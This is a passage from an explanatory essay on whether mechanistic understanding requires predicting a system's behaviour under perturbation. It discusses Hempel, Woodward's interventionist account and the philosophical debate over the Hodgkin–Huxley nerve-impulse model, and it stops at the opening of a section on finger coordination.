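# Whether a mechanistic understanding requires the ability to predict system behaviour under perturbation

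## What the question asks

In the philosophy of science, understanding a system mechanistically means knowing how the activities and arrangement of its parts produce its behaviour. Biologists look for this kind of understanding of cells, and neuroscientists of brains. Philosophers agree that it requires knowledge of the parts and their arrangement, but disagree about whether it also requires the ability to predict how the system would behave if something in it changed.

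An old-fashioned wall thermostat illustrates the extra ability to predict behaviour under perturbation. It contains a strip of two metals joined face to face. One metal expands more than the other as they warm, so the strip curls. When the room is cold, the strip touches an electrical contact, which completes a circuit and runs the boiler. As the room warms, the strip curls away from the contact, which breaks the circuit and stops the boiler.

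Somebody who has lived with this thermostat for a winter can predict, without ever opening the case, that the heating will come on at about 19 degrees and go off at about 21. Somebody else might open it and describe every part, down to the alloys and the screws, without having worked out which way the strip bends. If a repairer puts the strip in back to front, it curls towards the contact as it warms, so the boiler stays off in a cold house and runs without stopping in a hot one. If the repairer instead fits a strip of a single metal, touching the contact, it lengthens a little but hardly curls, and the boiler never switches off. Neither a winter of watching nor a list of parts is enough to predict these results.

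Swapping the strip is a perturbation, which here means any change to a system or its surroundings, whether precise or crude. So is standing a hot lamp under the thermostat, which makes the house go cold. The dispute is over whether the ability to predict the effects of perturbations is part of mechanistic understanding or only a useful addition to it.

### Mechanisms and models of them

Philosophers began to write about mechanisms in earnest in the 1990s, and they spent much of the first decade on definitions. Stuart Glennan required parts that interact according to causal laws. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver required entities and activities that produce regular changes. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen required a structure that performs a function. Most of the field has since settled on a less demanding definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms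 in Science* (2015) calls the minimal definition. Under it, a mechanism for a phenomenon is a set of parts that act and interact, arranged so that they are "responsible for" that phenomenon.

The phenomenon is the behaviour of the whole system that somebody wants to explain, and the choice of phenomenon determines what belongs to the mechanism. If the phenomenon is the boiler going on and off, the mechanism includes the strip but not the colour of the case. Mechanisms differ from heaps because their organisation matters. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a sandpile, whose grains can trade places without changing the pile's mass, with a mantle clock, whose parts cannot trade places at all. A mechanistic explanation accounts for a phenomenon by describing the parts, activities and organisation responsible for it.

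The minimal definition drops several requirements of earlier ones. A mechanism need not work regularly, since some work only once, and it need not serve a purpose or have parts that separate cleanly. The definition also does not explicitly mention prediction. But the phrase "responsible for" implies some notion of cause, and philosophers who accept the definition hold very different views of causation. For some, calling one part a cause of what another does means that changing the first would change the second. On that view, "responsible" already implies facts about perturbation. Others, such as Machamer and Jim Bogen, think causing consists of particular activities (pulling, binding, firing) that actually occur, and they distrust claims about what would have happened in other cases.

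A mechanism is different from a model of it. People can make predictions, and so can models, which are the diagrams, equations, simulations and verbal descriptions that represent a mechanism. The mechanism itself, such as the bending metal strip in a thermostat, does not predict anything. The two are easy to confuse because some philosophers, including Wesley Salmon, have used "explanation" to mean the causal structure in the world rather than anyone's account of it. An explanation in that sense cannot make predictions, so the claim that mechanistic explanation requires prediction must be about accounts and models, or about the people who use them.

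A model can also predict a system's behaviour without describing its mechanism. Craver and David Kaplan call a model of a mechanism phenomenal if it gives the inputs, the outputs and whatever modulates them, but not the relevant causal structure inside. "On at 19, off at 21" is a phenomenal model of the thermostat. Mechanists deny that such a model explains how the thermostat works, however well it predicts. *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) describes their position this way: a mechanistic model need not let anyone derive a statement of the thing it explains, but it must account for the system's capacity to give certain outputs for certain inputs. This requirement covers more than one case, since inputs vary, but it is weaker than requiring the ability to predict what happens when a part breaks.

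### Why a correct prediction may explain nothing

The mechanists were reacting against an older theory that tied explanation to derivation. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim 1948) begins with a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury first drops a little because the heat reaches the glass first, and the glass expands and leaves more room inside. The mercury then climbs quickly because the heat reaches it too, and it expands much more than glass does. Hempel and Oppenheim took this account to combine statements of the particular circumstances (a glass tube, partly full of mercury, in hot water) with general laws about how glass and mercury expand and conduct heat. Together, these statements and laws entail that the mercury will drop and then rise.

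Their theory, which philosophers call the covering-law model, holds that in every scientific explanation the description of the event must follow logically from the premises. The premises must be true and testable, and they must include at least one general law that the derivation needs. To explain an event is to show that it was to be expected, given the circumstances and the laws, so an adequate explanation could also have served as a prediction.

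The theory is attractive, and the thermometer example is a good explanation, but perhaps not because of the derivation. The standard objections are arguments that meet all the theory's conditions but explain nothing. Salmon set out the best known of them in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* (1989).

Suppose it is a law that a storm follows whenever the reading on a working barometer falls sharply. If the reading falls sharply, we can derive from the law that a storm is coming. The derivation is sound, so the forecast is right. But the falling reading doesn't explain the storm, because a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both.

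The other, which Salmon credits to Sylvain Bromberger, involves a flagpole. Suppose the pole is 10 metres tall and the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow is 10 divided by the tangent of 30 degrees, or about 17.3 metres long. That derivation explains the shadow's length. The same trigonometry also gives the pole's height from the shadow's length and the sun's angle. This second derivation uses the same law, is just as valid and gives the correct answer, but nobody thinks the pole is 10 metres tall because of its shadow.

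Salmon's diagnosis is that the pole causes the shadow, and not the other way round. In terms of perturbations, sawing two metres off the pole shortens the shadow to under 14 metres, but wiping out two metres of the shadow by shining a floodlight on its far end leaves the pole as it was. The backward calculation therefore gives the correct height only if nobody interferes with the shadow itself.

These cases show that derivation isn't enough for explanation, but they leave open whether it is needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes two reactions: keep the requirement that an explanation show its object was to be expected and add something to it, or drop the requirement. Michael Scriven gave a reason to drop it. Saying that a knee knocked the desk and caused an inkwell to tip over seems to explain the spill perfectly well,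 yet the statement contains no law and no derivation. Hempel replied that anyone who says "caused" here is tacitly claiming that some law connects knees and inkwells. Their exchange concerned expecting what did happen. The barometer and flagpole derivations get that right, but they go wrong about what would happen if somebody interfered.

### Interventions and what-if questions

Jim Woodward built a theory of explanation on this observation. In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997), he held that an explanation works by answering what-if questions about how the thing to be explained would have differed under different conditions. One of his examples is the electric field around a long charged wire. The textbook derivation from Coulomb's law gives the strength of the field. It also shows how the field would change if the wire carried more charge, if the distance were greater, or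 if the wire were bent into a loop, and it shows that swapping copper for iron would make no difference. Woodward took the ability to answer such questions to be both necessary and sufficient for explanation, a strong claim that makes laws optional.

The barometer is a problem for this theory as well, unless "if" is read carefully. In the ordinary sense, if the reading had not dropped, there would have been no storm, because a steady reading would have meant steady pressure. Woodward's remedy is to count only changes that he called interventions. An intervention on one variable with respect to another is a change in the first that affects the second, if at all, only through the first. It must also not be correlated with other causes of the second. Lowering the air pressure to lower the barometer reading is therefore not an intervention on the reading, because pressure affects storms directly.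 Setting the dial with a random number generator is an intervention, and if this is done repeatedly, the correlation between dial and storm disappears.

The definition doesn't mention people, so a natural event can be an intervention if it is caused in the right way, and we can ask what would happen under an intervention that nobody could ever carry out. The definition is also circular in one respect, because it explains causal claims in terms of other causal claims. Woodward replied that this circularity does no harm in practice. To find out whether a dial affects storms, an investigator needs to know how the dial got its setting, but doesn't need to know already whether dials affect storms.

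A generalisation is invariant under an intervention on its own variables if it continues to hold under that intervention. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" may be true, and it holds whatever the weather, but it fails if I add a different coin, because being in my pocket doesn't turn a coin into a dime. Invariance comes in degrees and need not be total.

Woodward's other recurring example is the height of a plant, and with some invented numbers it separates three things that are easy to run together. Suppose that

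height = 2 × water + 3 × fertiliser + U

where height is in centimetres, water is in litres over the season, fertiliser is in scoops, and U stands for everything else that affects the plant, such as seed and soil. Let U average 20 and have no connection with how much water or fertiliser the plant gets. And suppose that gardeners who water more also feed more, so that in the gardens we survey each plant gets, on average, one scoop for every two litres.

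We first observe the plants without intervening. Plants given 10 litres of water have had about 5 scoops and average 20 + 15 + 20 = 55 centimetres. Plants given 12 litres have had about 6 scoops and average 24 + 18 + 20 = 62 centimetres. The difference of 7 centimetres is an association, which is what we need to guess a plant's height from how much water it was given.

Next, we take plants that would have had 10 litres and 5 scoops and give them 12 litres, leaving the fertiliser unchanged. Their average is now 24 + 15 + 20 = 59 centimetres, so the intervention adds 4 centimetres. The survey's difference of 7 centimetres was accurate, but it would be the wrong prediction here because it doesn't measure the effect of changing the water alone.

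Finally, suppose one particular plant had 10 litres and 5 scoops and grew to only 50 centimetres. How tall would it have been with 12 litres? This plant's U must be 50 − 20 − 15 = 15, so it had a poor seed or poor soil. With 12 litres it would have reached 24 + 15 + 15 = 54 centimetres. To work this out, we need the equation, the change in water, and the U we inferred from the plant's actual height. The answer is a counterfactual in the narrow sense, a claim about how a past case would have gone under different conditions. Woodward used the word more broadly, for any claim about what would happen under an intervention.

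The example also shows why a perturbation need not be an intervention. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, imagined watering the plant with a high-pressure hose, which damages it. Both the amount of water and the plant's height change, but the height changes partly because of the damage, so an experimenter who attributed the change to the amount of water would be mistaken.

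Data on undisturbed systems, however plentiful, are not in general enough to show how a system works. Woodward took from the sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan two sets of equations for the same four variables. In one set, two of the variables influence each other. In the other set they don't, and the remaining two variables act on each of them directly. With the right coefficients, the two sets imply exactly the same statistical relations among all four variables, so no amount of passive observation could favour one over the other. But they imply different results under intervention. If somebody changes one of the first two variables, the other changes according to the first set of equations and stays the same according to the second. At most one set can therefore be right about how the system works, even though both predict its undisturbed behaviour equally well.

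Woodward also used invariance to say what makes one explanation deeper than another: it holds under a wider range of changes, and so answers more what-if questions. Hitchcock and Woodward's example is falling bodies. Galileo's law, with the height in metres and the time in seconds, is

height = 4.9 × time²

and it correctly gives 2 seconds for a fall of 19.6 metres. It remains correct if we raise or lower the starting point by moderate amounts. On Mars it fails, since there the same fall takes about three and a quarter seconds. Newton's laws cover both cases because the mass and the radius of the planet appear in them as variables. They tell us something about the fall on Earth that Galileo's law doesn't, namely that it depends on the Earth's mass.

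A generalization can cover more kinds of things without being deeper in this sense. Joining Galileo's law to Boyle's law of gases gives a statement that applies to more systems than either law alone, but we learn nothing new about any of them from it. On Hitchcock and Woodward's account, a poorer explanation can also give more accurate forecasts. They allowed that a rough rule fitted to local data can forecast better within its own domain than a deeper theory does, and they thought this common in biology and the social sciences.

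The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) records one objection to this view. If answering more what-if questions makes an explanation better, then the most detailed account is always best, and an explanation in terms of molecules is better than one in terms of temperature even where temperature is all that anybody needs. Woodward has contested this. The objection is about how to rank explanations, so somebody could accept it and still think that an account which answers no what-if questions explains nothing.

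### Four conditions on a model of a mechanism

So far the theory covers all causal explanation. In *What Is a Mechanism?*, Woodward (2002) applied it to mechanisms and proposed four conditions that a representation must meet to be an acceptable model of one. His example was a block sliding down a ramp, with gravity pulling it down and friction opposing its motion.

1. The model must describe "an organized or structured set of parts or components". For the block these are the two forces, which is a reminder that a component need not be a lump of matter.
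2. A generalisation that is "invariant under interventions" must describe how each component behaves. Friction is proportional to the force pressing the block against the ramp, and it goes on being so when that force changes, within limits.
3. These generalisations must be "independently changeable". Greasing the ramp alters the rule for friction and leaves the rule for gravity alone. Moving the ramp to a place with weaker gravity does the reverse: the friction itself falls, because the block presses less hard, but the rule that connects friction to pressure stays the same. Woodward called this property modularity.
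4. The model must allow us to see how "the overall output of the mechanism will vary under manipulation", both when the inputs to the components change and when the components themselves do.

The last condition makes prediction under perturbation part of the definition of a mechanism model, and modularity makes the condition possible to satisfy. If one component changes and the others still follow their old rules, we can combine those rules with the changed component's new behaviour to predict what the whole will do. Knowing the rules would be of little help if every change to one part altered the rules for all the others. The thermostat meets the condition because the reversed strip and the unaltered contact are enough to predict that the house will overheat.

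Woodward offered these as necessary conditions, so on his account a diagram from which nobody could learn the effects of any change is not a model of a mechanism. A definition can't settle the dispute by itself, but Woodward supported his with an example from molecular biology. The bacterium *E. coli* makes the enzymes that digest lactose only when lactose is present. According to François Jacob and Jacques Monod, a repressor protein normally sits on the DNA and blocks the genes for these enzymes. When lactose is present, a product of it called allolactose disables the repressor, and the genes switch on. Allolactose therefore causes the enzymes to appear by removing a block, without passing any energy to the genes. Woodward argued that no list of activities such as pushing and binding captures the overall link between allolactose and the enzymes, whereas saying that changing the first changes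 the second captures it easily.

He also pointed out that the model amounts to a set of predictions about experiments. Cells with a defective repressor gene should make the enzymes with or without lactose, and they do. Cells that lack both a working repressor gene and a working gene for one of the enzymes start making that enzyme when they receive both genes, then stop after a while, presumably because the repressor has built up by then. If lactose had instead switched the genes on directly, the cells with the defective repressor gene should not have made the enzymes without lactose.

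Philosophers who adopted the minimal definition deliberately left out modularity so that the definition would cover mechanisms whose parts are less separable than modularity requires. Woodward observed that psychologists often draw mechanisms as boxes joined by arrows, but seldom have convincing evidence that what happens in one box could be changed without changing the others. Under his conditions, this lack of evidence is a reason to doubt that the diagrams show mechanisms at all, whereas under the minimal definition it might mean only that the parts are closely tied together.

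### Three readings of the requirement

Woodward's fourth condition, that the model must allow *us* to see what would happen, is slightly ambiguous. It could mean that the answers follow from the model, or that a person who has the model can work them out. His biological example adds a third idea, that biologists came to trust the model partly because such answers turned out to be right. "Mechanistic understanding requires prediction under perturbation" can therefore mean any of these three things.

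The prediction requirement can apply to explanations. An account of parts and organisation then explains a phenomenon mechanistically only if it implies answers to some what-if questions, whether or not anyone can work them out. The complete circuit diagram of a machine with a million parts could meet this requirement even if no engineer could trace the effect of cutting a wire.

The requirement can apply to people, so that a person understands a mechanism only if they can work out at least some of the ways it would behave under perturbation. On this reading, a circuit diagram doesn't give an engineer understanding if the engineer can't follow it. Mechanists generally hold that a good explanatory model should produce understanding in people with the right background, but that claim is weaker and leaves open what understanding consists of. A student may recite perfectly how a thermostat's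 two-metal strip works without knowing what would happen if the strip were reversed. Someone who has repaired dozens of faulty thermostats may be able to predict the effect from experience but not explain it.

The requirement can also be about evidence, rather than the content of the explanation or anyone's abilities. On this reading, we should not believe a mechanistic explanation until its predictions about perturbations have proved correct. This reading is open to a kind of doubt that the others are not, because there are other ways to find out how a system works, such as opening it up and looking inside.

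The three questions can have different answers. Somebody who thinks, with Machamer and Bogen, that an explanation need only describe the activities that actually occur can deny that it must predict behaviour under perturbation, and still want to see perturbation experiments before believing it. Woodward's position allows nearly the opposite combination. In his view, an explanation can imply answers about interventions that no one could ever perform, and those answers are part of what we learn about the world from it, even though no experiment will check them.

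## The Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse

In 1952 the Cambridge physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for calculating the shape and speed of a nerve impulse. Their paper, *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, also predicted, mostly correctly, how a nerve would respond to many disturbances. The work won them a Nobel Prize in 1963. Yet nobody at the time knew which molecules in the nerve were responsible for the impulse, and Hodgkin and Huxley warned readers not to infer the molecules from the equations. Since the mid-2000s, philosophers have argued about whether the model explains the impulse or only predicts it.

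### How a nerve fibre fires

A nerve cell sends signals along a thin fibre, the axon. The axon's membrane separates two salty fluids, with more sodium outside and more potassium inside. At rest, the inside is 60 to 70 millivolts negative compared with the outside. If a stimulus reduces this difference beyond a threshold, the membrane lets in sodium ions, and their positive charge makes the inside about 35 millivolts positive. The membrane then shuts sodium out and lets potassium, which is also positive, flow out. The voltage falls slightly past its resting value before returning to it. Physiologists call this spike an action potential. Each stretch of axon that fires sets off the next, so the spike travels along the axon. For a short time after firing, called the refractory period, the axon is difficult or impossible to fire again.

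The nerve impulse is hard to study because the voltage across the membrane affects how easily ions cross it, and the current those ions carry changes the voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley broke this loop with the voltage clamp, which shifts the voltage to a chosen value and holds it there by supplying whatever current cancels the effect of the ions, so this current measures the ions' flow. In Woodward's terms, the clamp is an intervention on the voltage, because the experimenter, not the ions, sets it. They used the giant axon of the squid, which is about half a millimetre thick and has room for a long electrode. To tell the sodium current from the potassium current, they repeated the measurements in sea water with the sodium replaced by choline.

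### The equations

Hodgkin and Huxley treated the membrane as an electrical circuit in which current can take four routes side by side. The total current is the sum of the four:

I = C dV/dt + ḡ<sub>K</sub> n⁴ (V − V<sub>K</sub>) + ḡ<sub>Na</sub> m³h (V − V<sub>Na</sub>) + ḡ<sub>l</sub> (V − V<sub>l</sub>)

- I is the current through one square centimetre of membrane.
- V is the distance of the voltage from its resting value, and dV/dt is the rate at which it changes.
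- C is the membrane's capacitance, meaning its ability to store charge, so C dV/dt is the current that goes into charging it.
- ḡ<sub>K</sub> and ḡ<sub>Na</sub> are the highest conductances the membrane can have for potassium and for sodium. Conductance is the ease with which current passes. ḡ<sub>l</sub> is a small constant conductance for the leakage of other ions, mainly chloride.
- V<sub>K</sub>, V<sub>Na</sub> and V<sub>l</sub> are the voltages at which each of these currents would stop, because the electrical force on the ions would balance their tendency to diffuse.
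- n, m and h are numbers between 0 and 1. The products n⁴ and m³h give the fraction of the highest conductance that is available at a given moment.

Apart from the gating terms n, m and h, this is fairly ordinary physics. Each ionic current is a conductance multiplied by a driving voltage, as in Ohm's law. The gating terms contain the new claims, and each of them follows an equation of the same form:

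dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

The rates α and β depend only on the voltage. After a sudden change in voltage, n therefore moves towards a new steady value, quickly at first and then more slowly.

Hodgkin and Huxley chose the powers to fit the shape of their measurements. When the clamp reduces the voltage difference across the membrane, the potassium conductance rises after a delay, but when the voltage returns to rest, it falls without one. A single n would match the fall but not the delay, because n changes fastest at the start in either direction. Its fourth power matches both. In half the time n takes to cover 63 per cent of the distance to its new value, n⁴ reaches only 2 per cent of its final value if n is rising from 0 towards 1, but loses 86 per cent of its initial value if n is falling from 1 towards 0. A fifth or sixth power might have matched the delay more closely, but Hodgkin and Huxley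 did not think the improvement worth the extra complication.

A third power, m³, was enough to describe the rise in sodium conductance. But the conductance falls again while the clamp is still holding the voltage, so Hodgkin and Huxley multiplied m³ by h, a variable that drops as m climbs. They called this decline in conductance inactivation. A single variable with a more complicated equation might have worked instead, but they chose to use both m and h because that was easier.

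Hodgkin and Huxley did suggest a physical interpretation, in which potassium might cross the membrane only where four charged particles have all moved into the right position. If each particle independently has a probability n of being in position, the probability that all four are is n⁴. Sodium might need three such particles in place and a fourth, blocking particle out of the way. They added that this interpretation was "unlikely to provide a correct picture of the membrane".

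### What the equations predicted

Hodgkin and Huxley took all the constants from axons whose voltage a clamp held fixed. An impulse occurs only when the voltage is free to change, so calculating one from these constants tested the model under conditions that had not been used to fit it. They adjusted nothing to improve the result.

The speed of the impulse was the most laborious calculation. The equation for a travelling impulse includes its speed, which Hodgkin and Huxley didn't know, so they had to guess a speed and solve the equation in small time steps. If the guess was wrong, the calculated voltage diverged towards plus or minus infinity. It returned to rest after the spike only if the guess was correct. For one axon, whose thickness and electrical properties they had measured, they calculated a speed of 18.8 metres per second. The impulse in that axon actually travelled at 21.2 metres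 per second, so the calculated speed was about 11 per cent too low. The equations also imply that speed increases with the square root of the axon's radius, so an axon four times as thick conducts twice as fast, other things being equal.

The calculated threshold was about 6 millivolts and the measured one about 8. The calculated conductance at the peak of the spike was between 31 and 53 units, depending on conditions. Earlier experiments by Kenneth Cole and Howard Curtis had found an average of 40.

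Several of the predictions concern perturbations that squid don't encounter in nature. A second shock soon after the first produces almost no response, but after longer delays it produces increasingly large spikes. Warming the axon shortens the spike. A current that rises slowly enough never fires the axon, however strong it becomes. The equations also account for an odd effect called anode break. If an experimenter makes the inside of the axon more negative than usual for a while and then stops, the axon fires, although nothing has pushed it towards its threshold. According to the equations, the extra negativity lowers n and raises h, and both take time to recover. When the voltage returns to its resting value, less potassium than usual is leaving and more sodium than usual can enter, so the voltage keeps rising and the axon produces a spike.

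The model also made some errors. The calculated spikes had peaks that were too sharp, which Hodgkin and Huxley traced to the potassium conductance rising too early because its equation used only a fourth power. The equations also gave too large an exchange of potassium during each impulse, which they could not satisfactorily explain. They limited their claims to short-term responses in an isolated squid axon. Such an axon slowly runs down as sodium leaks in and potassium leaks out, and so does the axon in the equations. A living animal must have some further process that restores the balance. The equations don't include that process, so they can't be used to predict what would happen if it stopped.

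### What Hodgkin and Huxley thought they had explained

Near the end of the paper, Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that the agreement with experiment was no evidence that their equations were "anything more than an empirical description" of how the conductances change. They thought that quite different equations could have fitted the voltage-clamp data equally well and would probably have predicted the impulse just as successfully. The success of their equations was therefore not evidence for the particles they had in mind.

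Hodgkin and Huxley had reason to be careful, because an earlier model of theirs had failed. They had begun their experiments with the idea that a negatively charged carrier molecule moves each sodium ion across the membrane. This model fitted the relation between voltage and sodium current reasonably well, but it also implied that a large outward current should come before the inward one, and they found no sign of it.

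Hodgkin and Huxley were more confident in the next paragraph of the paper, where they considered it established that fairly simple changes in permeability, controlled by voltage, are "a sufficient explanation of the wide range of phenomena" they had calculated. The two passages are consistent if they concern different questions. Hodgkin and Huxley could explain that the voltage spikes because the sodium conductance rises and falls and the potassium conductance follows, but they didn't know why the conductances change with voltage in that way. Their successful predictions are good evidence about the currents but poor evidence about the particles, because rival accounts of the particles would have led to the same predictions about every experiment they could then perform.

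### Craver's case that the model only predicts

Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, emphasised the cautious passage. He compared the model to Ptolemy's astronomy, which gives the positions of the planets by combining circles that need not correspond to anything in the sky. On his view the gating terms are like those circles. They reproduce the changes in conductance, but a table of values would reproduce them equally well.

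His argument relies on two ways of grading a model. The first is by how much of the mechanism it includes. A phenomenal model includes none of it. A sketch includes some parts and activities but leaves gaps, which scientists sometimes cover with words such as "activate" or "encode" that name a job but not what does it. An ideally complete description would include everything relevant, though Craver thought it would be too unwieldy for anybody to use. The second is by how well the model's parts correspond to the real ones. A how-possibly model describes parts that could produce the phenomenon, whether or not they exist, and a how-actually model describes the parts that do produce it. How-plausibly models fall in between and fit what is known so far. A model can be detailed and still be only how-possibly. For example, we can completely describe the mechanism a slide rule uses to multiply numbers,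 but people don't multiply that way.

Craver classed the equations for n, m and h as phenomenal, the story about particles as how-possibly, and what physiologists already knew about ions and currents as a sketch. He thought the explanation came only when Bertil Hille, Clay Armstrong and others showed, over decades, that the ions pass through channels, which are proteins with a pore and a gate. Hille recalled that at meetings between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would ask anyone who said "channel" to declare first that the word implied nothing about mechanism.

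Craver's position is less severe than the comparison with Ptolemy suggests. He allowed that the equations carry "considerable explanatory weight" when combined with the circuit diagram and an account of how membranes and channels work. His complaint was that the equations alone, like the trigonometry of the flagpole and its shadow, don't show which quantities are causes and which are effects.

Craver conceded that more examples would not settle the matter with someone who thinks that Ptolemy did explain the planets and that scientists who deny it are too strict. He therefore argued on practical grounds that a person who knows the mechanism can answer more what-if questions, because they know why a regularity holds and so when it will fail. He illustrated this with Daniel Povinelli's experiments, in which chimpanzees had to use a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube without dropping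 it into a trap in the floor. Three of the seven learned to put the stick in at the end farther from the peanut. They kept doing this when Povinelli turned the tube over so that the trap was harmlessly on top, apparently because they had learned a rule and not how the trap worked. This is weaker evidence than Craver suggested, because the old rule still gets the peanut out.

Another difficulty with the practical defence is that being able to answer more what-if questions is a matter of degree. Craver granted that scientists can answer some with a phenomenal model, and they can answer a great many with the 1952 equations. His defence is a good reason to prefer an account that includes channels, but it doesn't show that an account without them explains nothing. To show that, Craver also had to require that the things in a model correspond to real parts.

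### The replies

Weber (2006), in *Causes without Mechanisms*, argued that fitting the equations to data and making false assumptions about particles do not affect whether the model explains. Its generalisations are invariant under interventions, and Weber counted this and the model's physical laws in its favour. He conceded that the gating terms came from curve fitting and attributed the model's explanatory power to its other parts. In reply, Craver, in *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model*, pointed out that the model looks like a perfect case for the covering-law theory. If Hodgkin and Huxley were right to deny that it explains, it is another case in which derivation from laws is not enough for explanation.

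Schaffner, in *Theories, Models, and Equations in Biology*, thought that biology seldom has general theories like those of physics and instead has collections of model cases that researchers extend by analogy to other organisms. He called the squid model an "emergent unifier" of this kind. Bogen (2006), in *The Hodgkin-Huxley Equations and the Concrete Model*, agreed that much of the equations' importance lies in applying results from squid to other neurons, though he sided with Craver on explanation. A model can be useful in this way whether or not it explains anything, so Schaffner's point doesn't settle the dispute.

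Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, objected to calling the model a "sketch". A sketch has gaps that its author would fill if they could, whereas an abstraction leaves out details because they don't matter to the question. Levy thought Hodgkin and Huxley were asking how events in many molecules add up to the behaviour of a whole axon. To answer this, they needed to assume only that the membrane contains many separate gates, each of which is either open or shut, is selective for one ion, and has a chance of being open that depends on the voltage and not on neighbouring gates.

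Gates that open and shut at random can produce a smooth curve for the whole axon, whatever they are made of, because there are so many of them. Suppose each gate has a 30 per cent chance of being open. Of 100 gates, about 30 will be open, but the number will typically be off by 4 or 5, which is a sizeable flicker. Of a million gates, about 300,000 will be open, and the number will typically be off by fewer than 500, which is too small a flicker to notice.

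Hodgkin and Huxley had some evidence for this. They had excluded the carrier, and they had found that warming an axon speeds up the rise in sodium conductance but hardly changes its maximum, as expected if heat makes gates move faster without adding any. Frederick Sigworth and Erwin Neher confirmed it in 1980 by recording the current through single sodium channels in rat muscle cells. Each current switched on and off in steps at random moments, and several hundred of them added together gave the familiar smooth curve. Levy stressed that these recordings did not depend on knowing a channel's structure.

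This reply is strong within its limits, but it fits the history less well. Hodgkin recalled that he and Huxley had hoped to find the molecular mechanism and settled for equations as a "more pedestrian aim" when the electrical data proved too general. Levy acknowledged this and argued that, with their final model, they answered a different question from the one they began with. He also agreed that the model doesn't explain how a gate works.

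Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, went further and defended the gating terms as causal claims. Hodgkin and Huxley wrote about sodium entry causing the rise of the spike, and each part of their equations implies that an experimenter could change one thing without changing others. Because h is separate from m, for example, it should be possible to abolish inactivation without stopping sodium from entering. In 1973 Armstrong, Francisco Bezanilla and Eduardo Rojas did this with enzymes inside the axon. But their experiment also showed that the inactivating particle does not itself respond to voltage in the way the equations imply. Pence argued that if the equations can be wrong about an intervention, they must describe the world, and so Ptolemy's circles are a bad comparison.

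Pence also thought Craver and Bogen had misdescribed the curve fitting. Hodgkin and Huxley first assumed a causal structure, in which particles move in response to voltage, and then used the data to estimate numbers within it, whereas drawing a convenient line through some points requires no claim about causes. The exponents in their equations turned out to be close to the real numbers of channel subunits. Potassium channels have four, as in the equations, and sodium channels have four where the equations have three. Craver regarded such matches as luck, and for potassium Hodgkin and Huxley's paper somewhat supports him, since they chose four over five or six for convenience.

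Pence ended with a compromise, that the model explains the action potential if the term means the spike and its electrical behaviour, as it did for physiologists in 1952, but is only a sketch if the term includes everything the molecules do. Siegel and Craver, in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, later made a similar distinction using the gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. The law helps to explain why a balloon pops when a child heats it with a hair dryer. It doesn't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that fact in symbols, and an explanation has to mention molecules. They required an account of how a system works to reveal something about what is inside it, though not everything. By that standard the 1952 model explains the spike at least partly, because it divides the current into its sodium and potassium components,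 but it doesn't explain why the conductances depend on voltage.

### What can be predicted only with channels

Singam and Saraswat, in *Is the Hodgkin-Huxley Model an Incomplete Explanation of the Action Potential?*, side with Craver, arguing that the model lacks details needed to manipulate and control the impulse. Whether those details are needed depends on the manipulation. Physiologists can change the temperature, the voltage or the amount of sodium outside the axon, and the equations can represent each of these changes. When Hodgkin and Huxley lowered the sodium outside far enough, the sodium current reversed direction but kept the same timing. Changing the driving force had not affected the gating, as the equations require.

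The effect of a poison is harder to predict. Tetrodotoxin stops sodium from passing through its channels, and Craver thought that anyone who truly understands the impulse should be able to say why an axon exposed to it doesn't fire. The equations supply part of the answer. With ḡ<sub>Na</sub> at zero, there is no sodium current, and the remaining terms return the voltage to rest without a spike. The equations can also be used to calculate the effect of blocking only half the channels. But they contain no information about tetrodotoxin, so nobody could work out from them that it would block sodium channels and not potassium channels.

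So the prediction has two stages, one from the poison to a number in the equations and one from that number to the impulse. The equations are enough for the second stage. A physiologist who had never heard of channels could complete the first by putting a poisoned axon in the voltage clamp and measuring the new ḡ<sub>Na</sub>, and could then predict the threshold and speed of the impulse. But without knowing about channels, they could not predict the poison's effect before trying it. The same is true of the enzymes that abolished inactivation. The equations can be used to predict what follows if h stays at 1, but not which substance would keep it there.

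The advantage of knowing the parts is clearer with mutations. In the modern account, a ball of protein on a flexible chain inactivates the sodium channel by swinging into it and plugging it. Somebody who knows this can predict that cutting the chain will prevent inactivation and that changing the size of the ball will alter it. The 1952 equations have no term for a chain. But knowing the parts doesn't make the effects of every mutation predictable. Pence observed that researchers still did not calculate the gating rates from the channel's structure, and that they used "conformational change" much as Hodgkin and Huxley had used "inactivation".

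Predicting the effects of some perturbations does not require knowing the channels' structure. If an experimenter isolates a patch of membrane with only a few channels, the smooth conductance curve breaks up into random steps. The equations, read simply as a description of conductance, do not predict these steps, but Levy's picture of independent gates does, and it requires no knowledge of proteins.

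In other cases, knowledge of channels also corrects the second stage. The equations treat m and h as independently changeable, as Woodward's modularity condition requires of a mechanism's components. But if the inactivating particle doesn't itself respond to voltage, its timing must depend on something else that does, and the opening of the channel is an obvious candidate. A mutation that slowed the opening would then delay inactivation too. Someone using the 1952 equations would slow m, leave h alone, and predict the wrong impulse, even though the equations work well for a normal axon.

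## Rhythmic finger movement

The best-known model of coordinated movement predicts how people's fingers respond to several kinds of disturbance. Unlike the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which at least separate a sodium current from a potassium current, it has no terms for nerves or muscles. The model is therefore a good case for asking whether such predictions can explain anything by themselves.

The effect it describes is easy to reproduce. A person wags both index fingers from side to side in parallel, like windscreen wipers, so that one points inwards while the other points outwards. As the pace rises, the fingers slip into a second pattern, in which both point inwards and then both point outwards. If the person then slows down, the fingers stay in the second pattern. They also stay in it if the person starts there and speeds up. Researchers call the first pattern anti-phase and the second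 in-phase, but this section calls them "opposed" and "matched".

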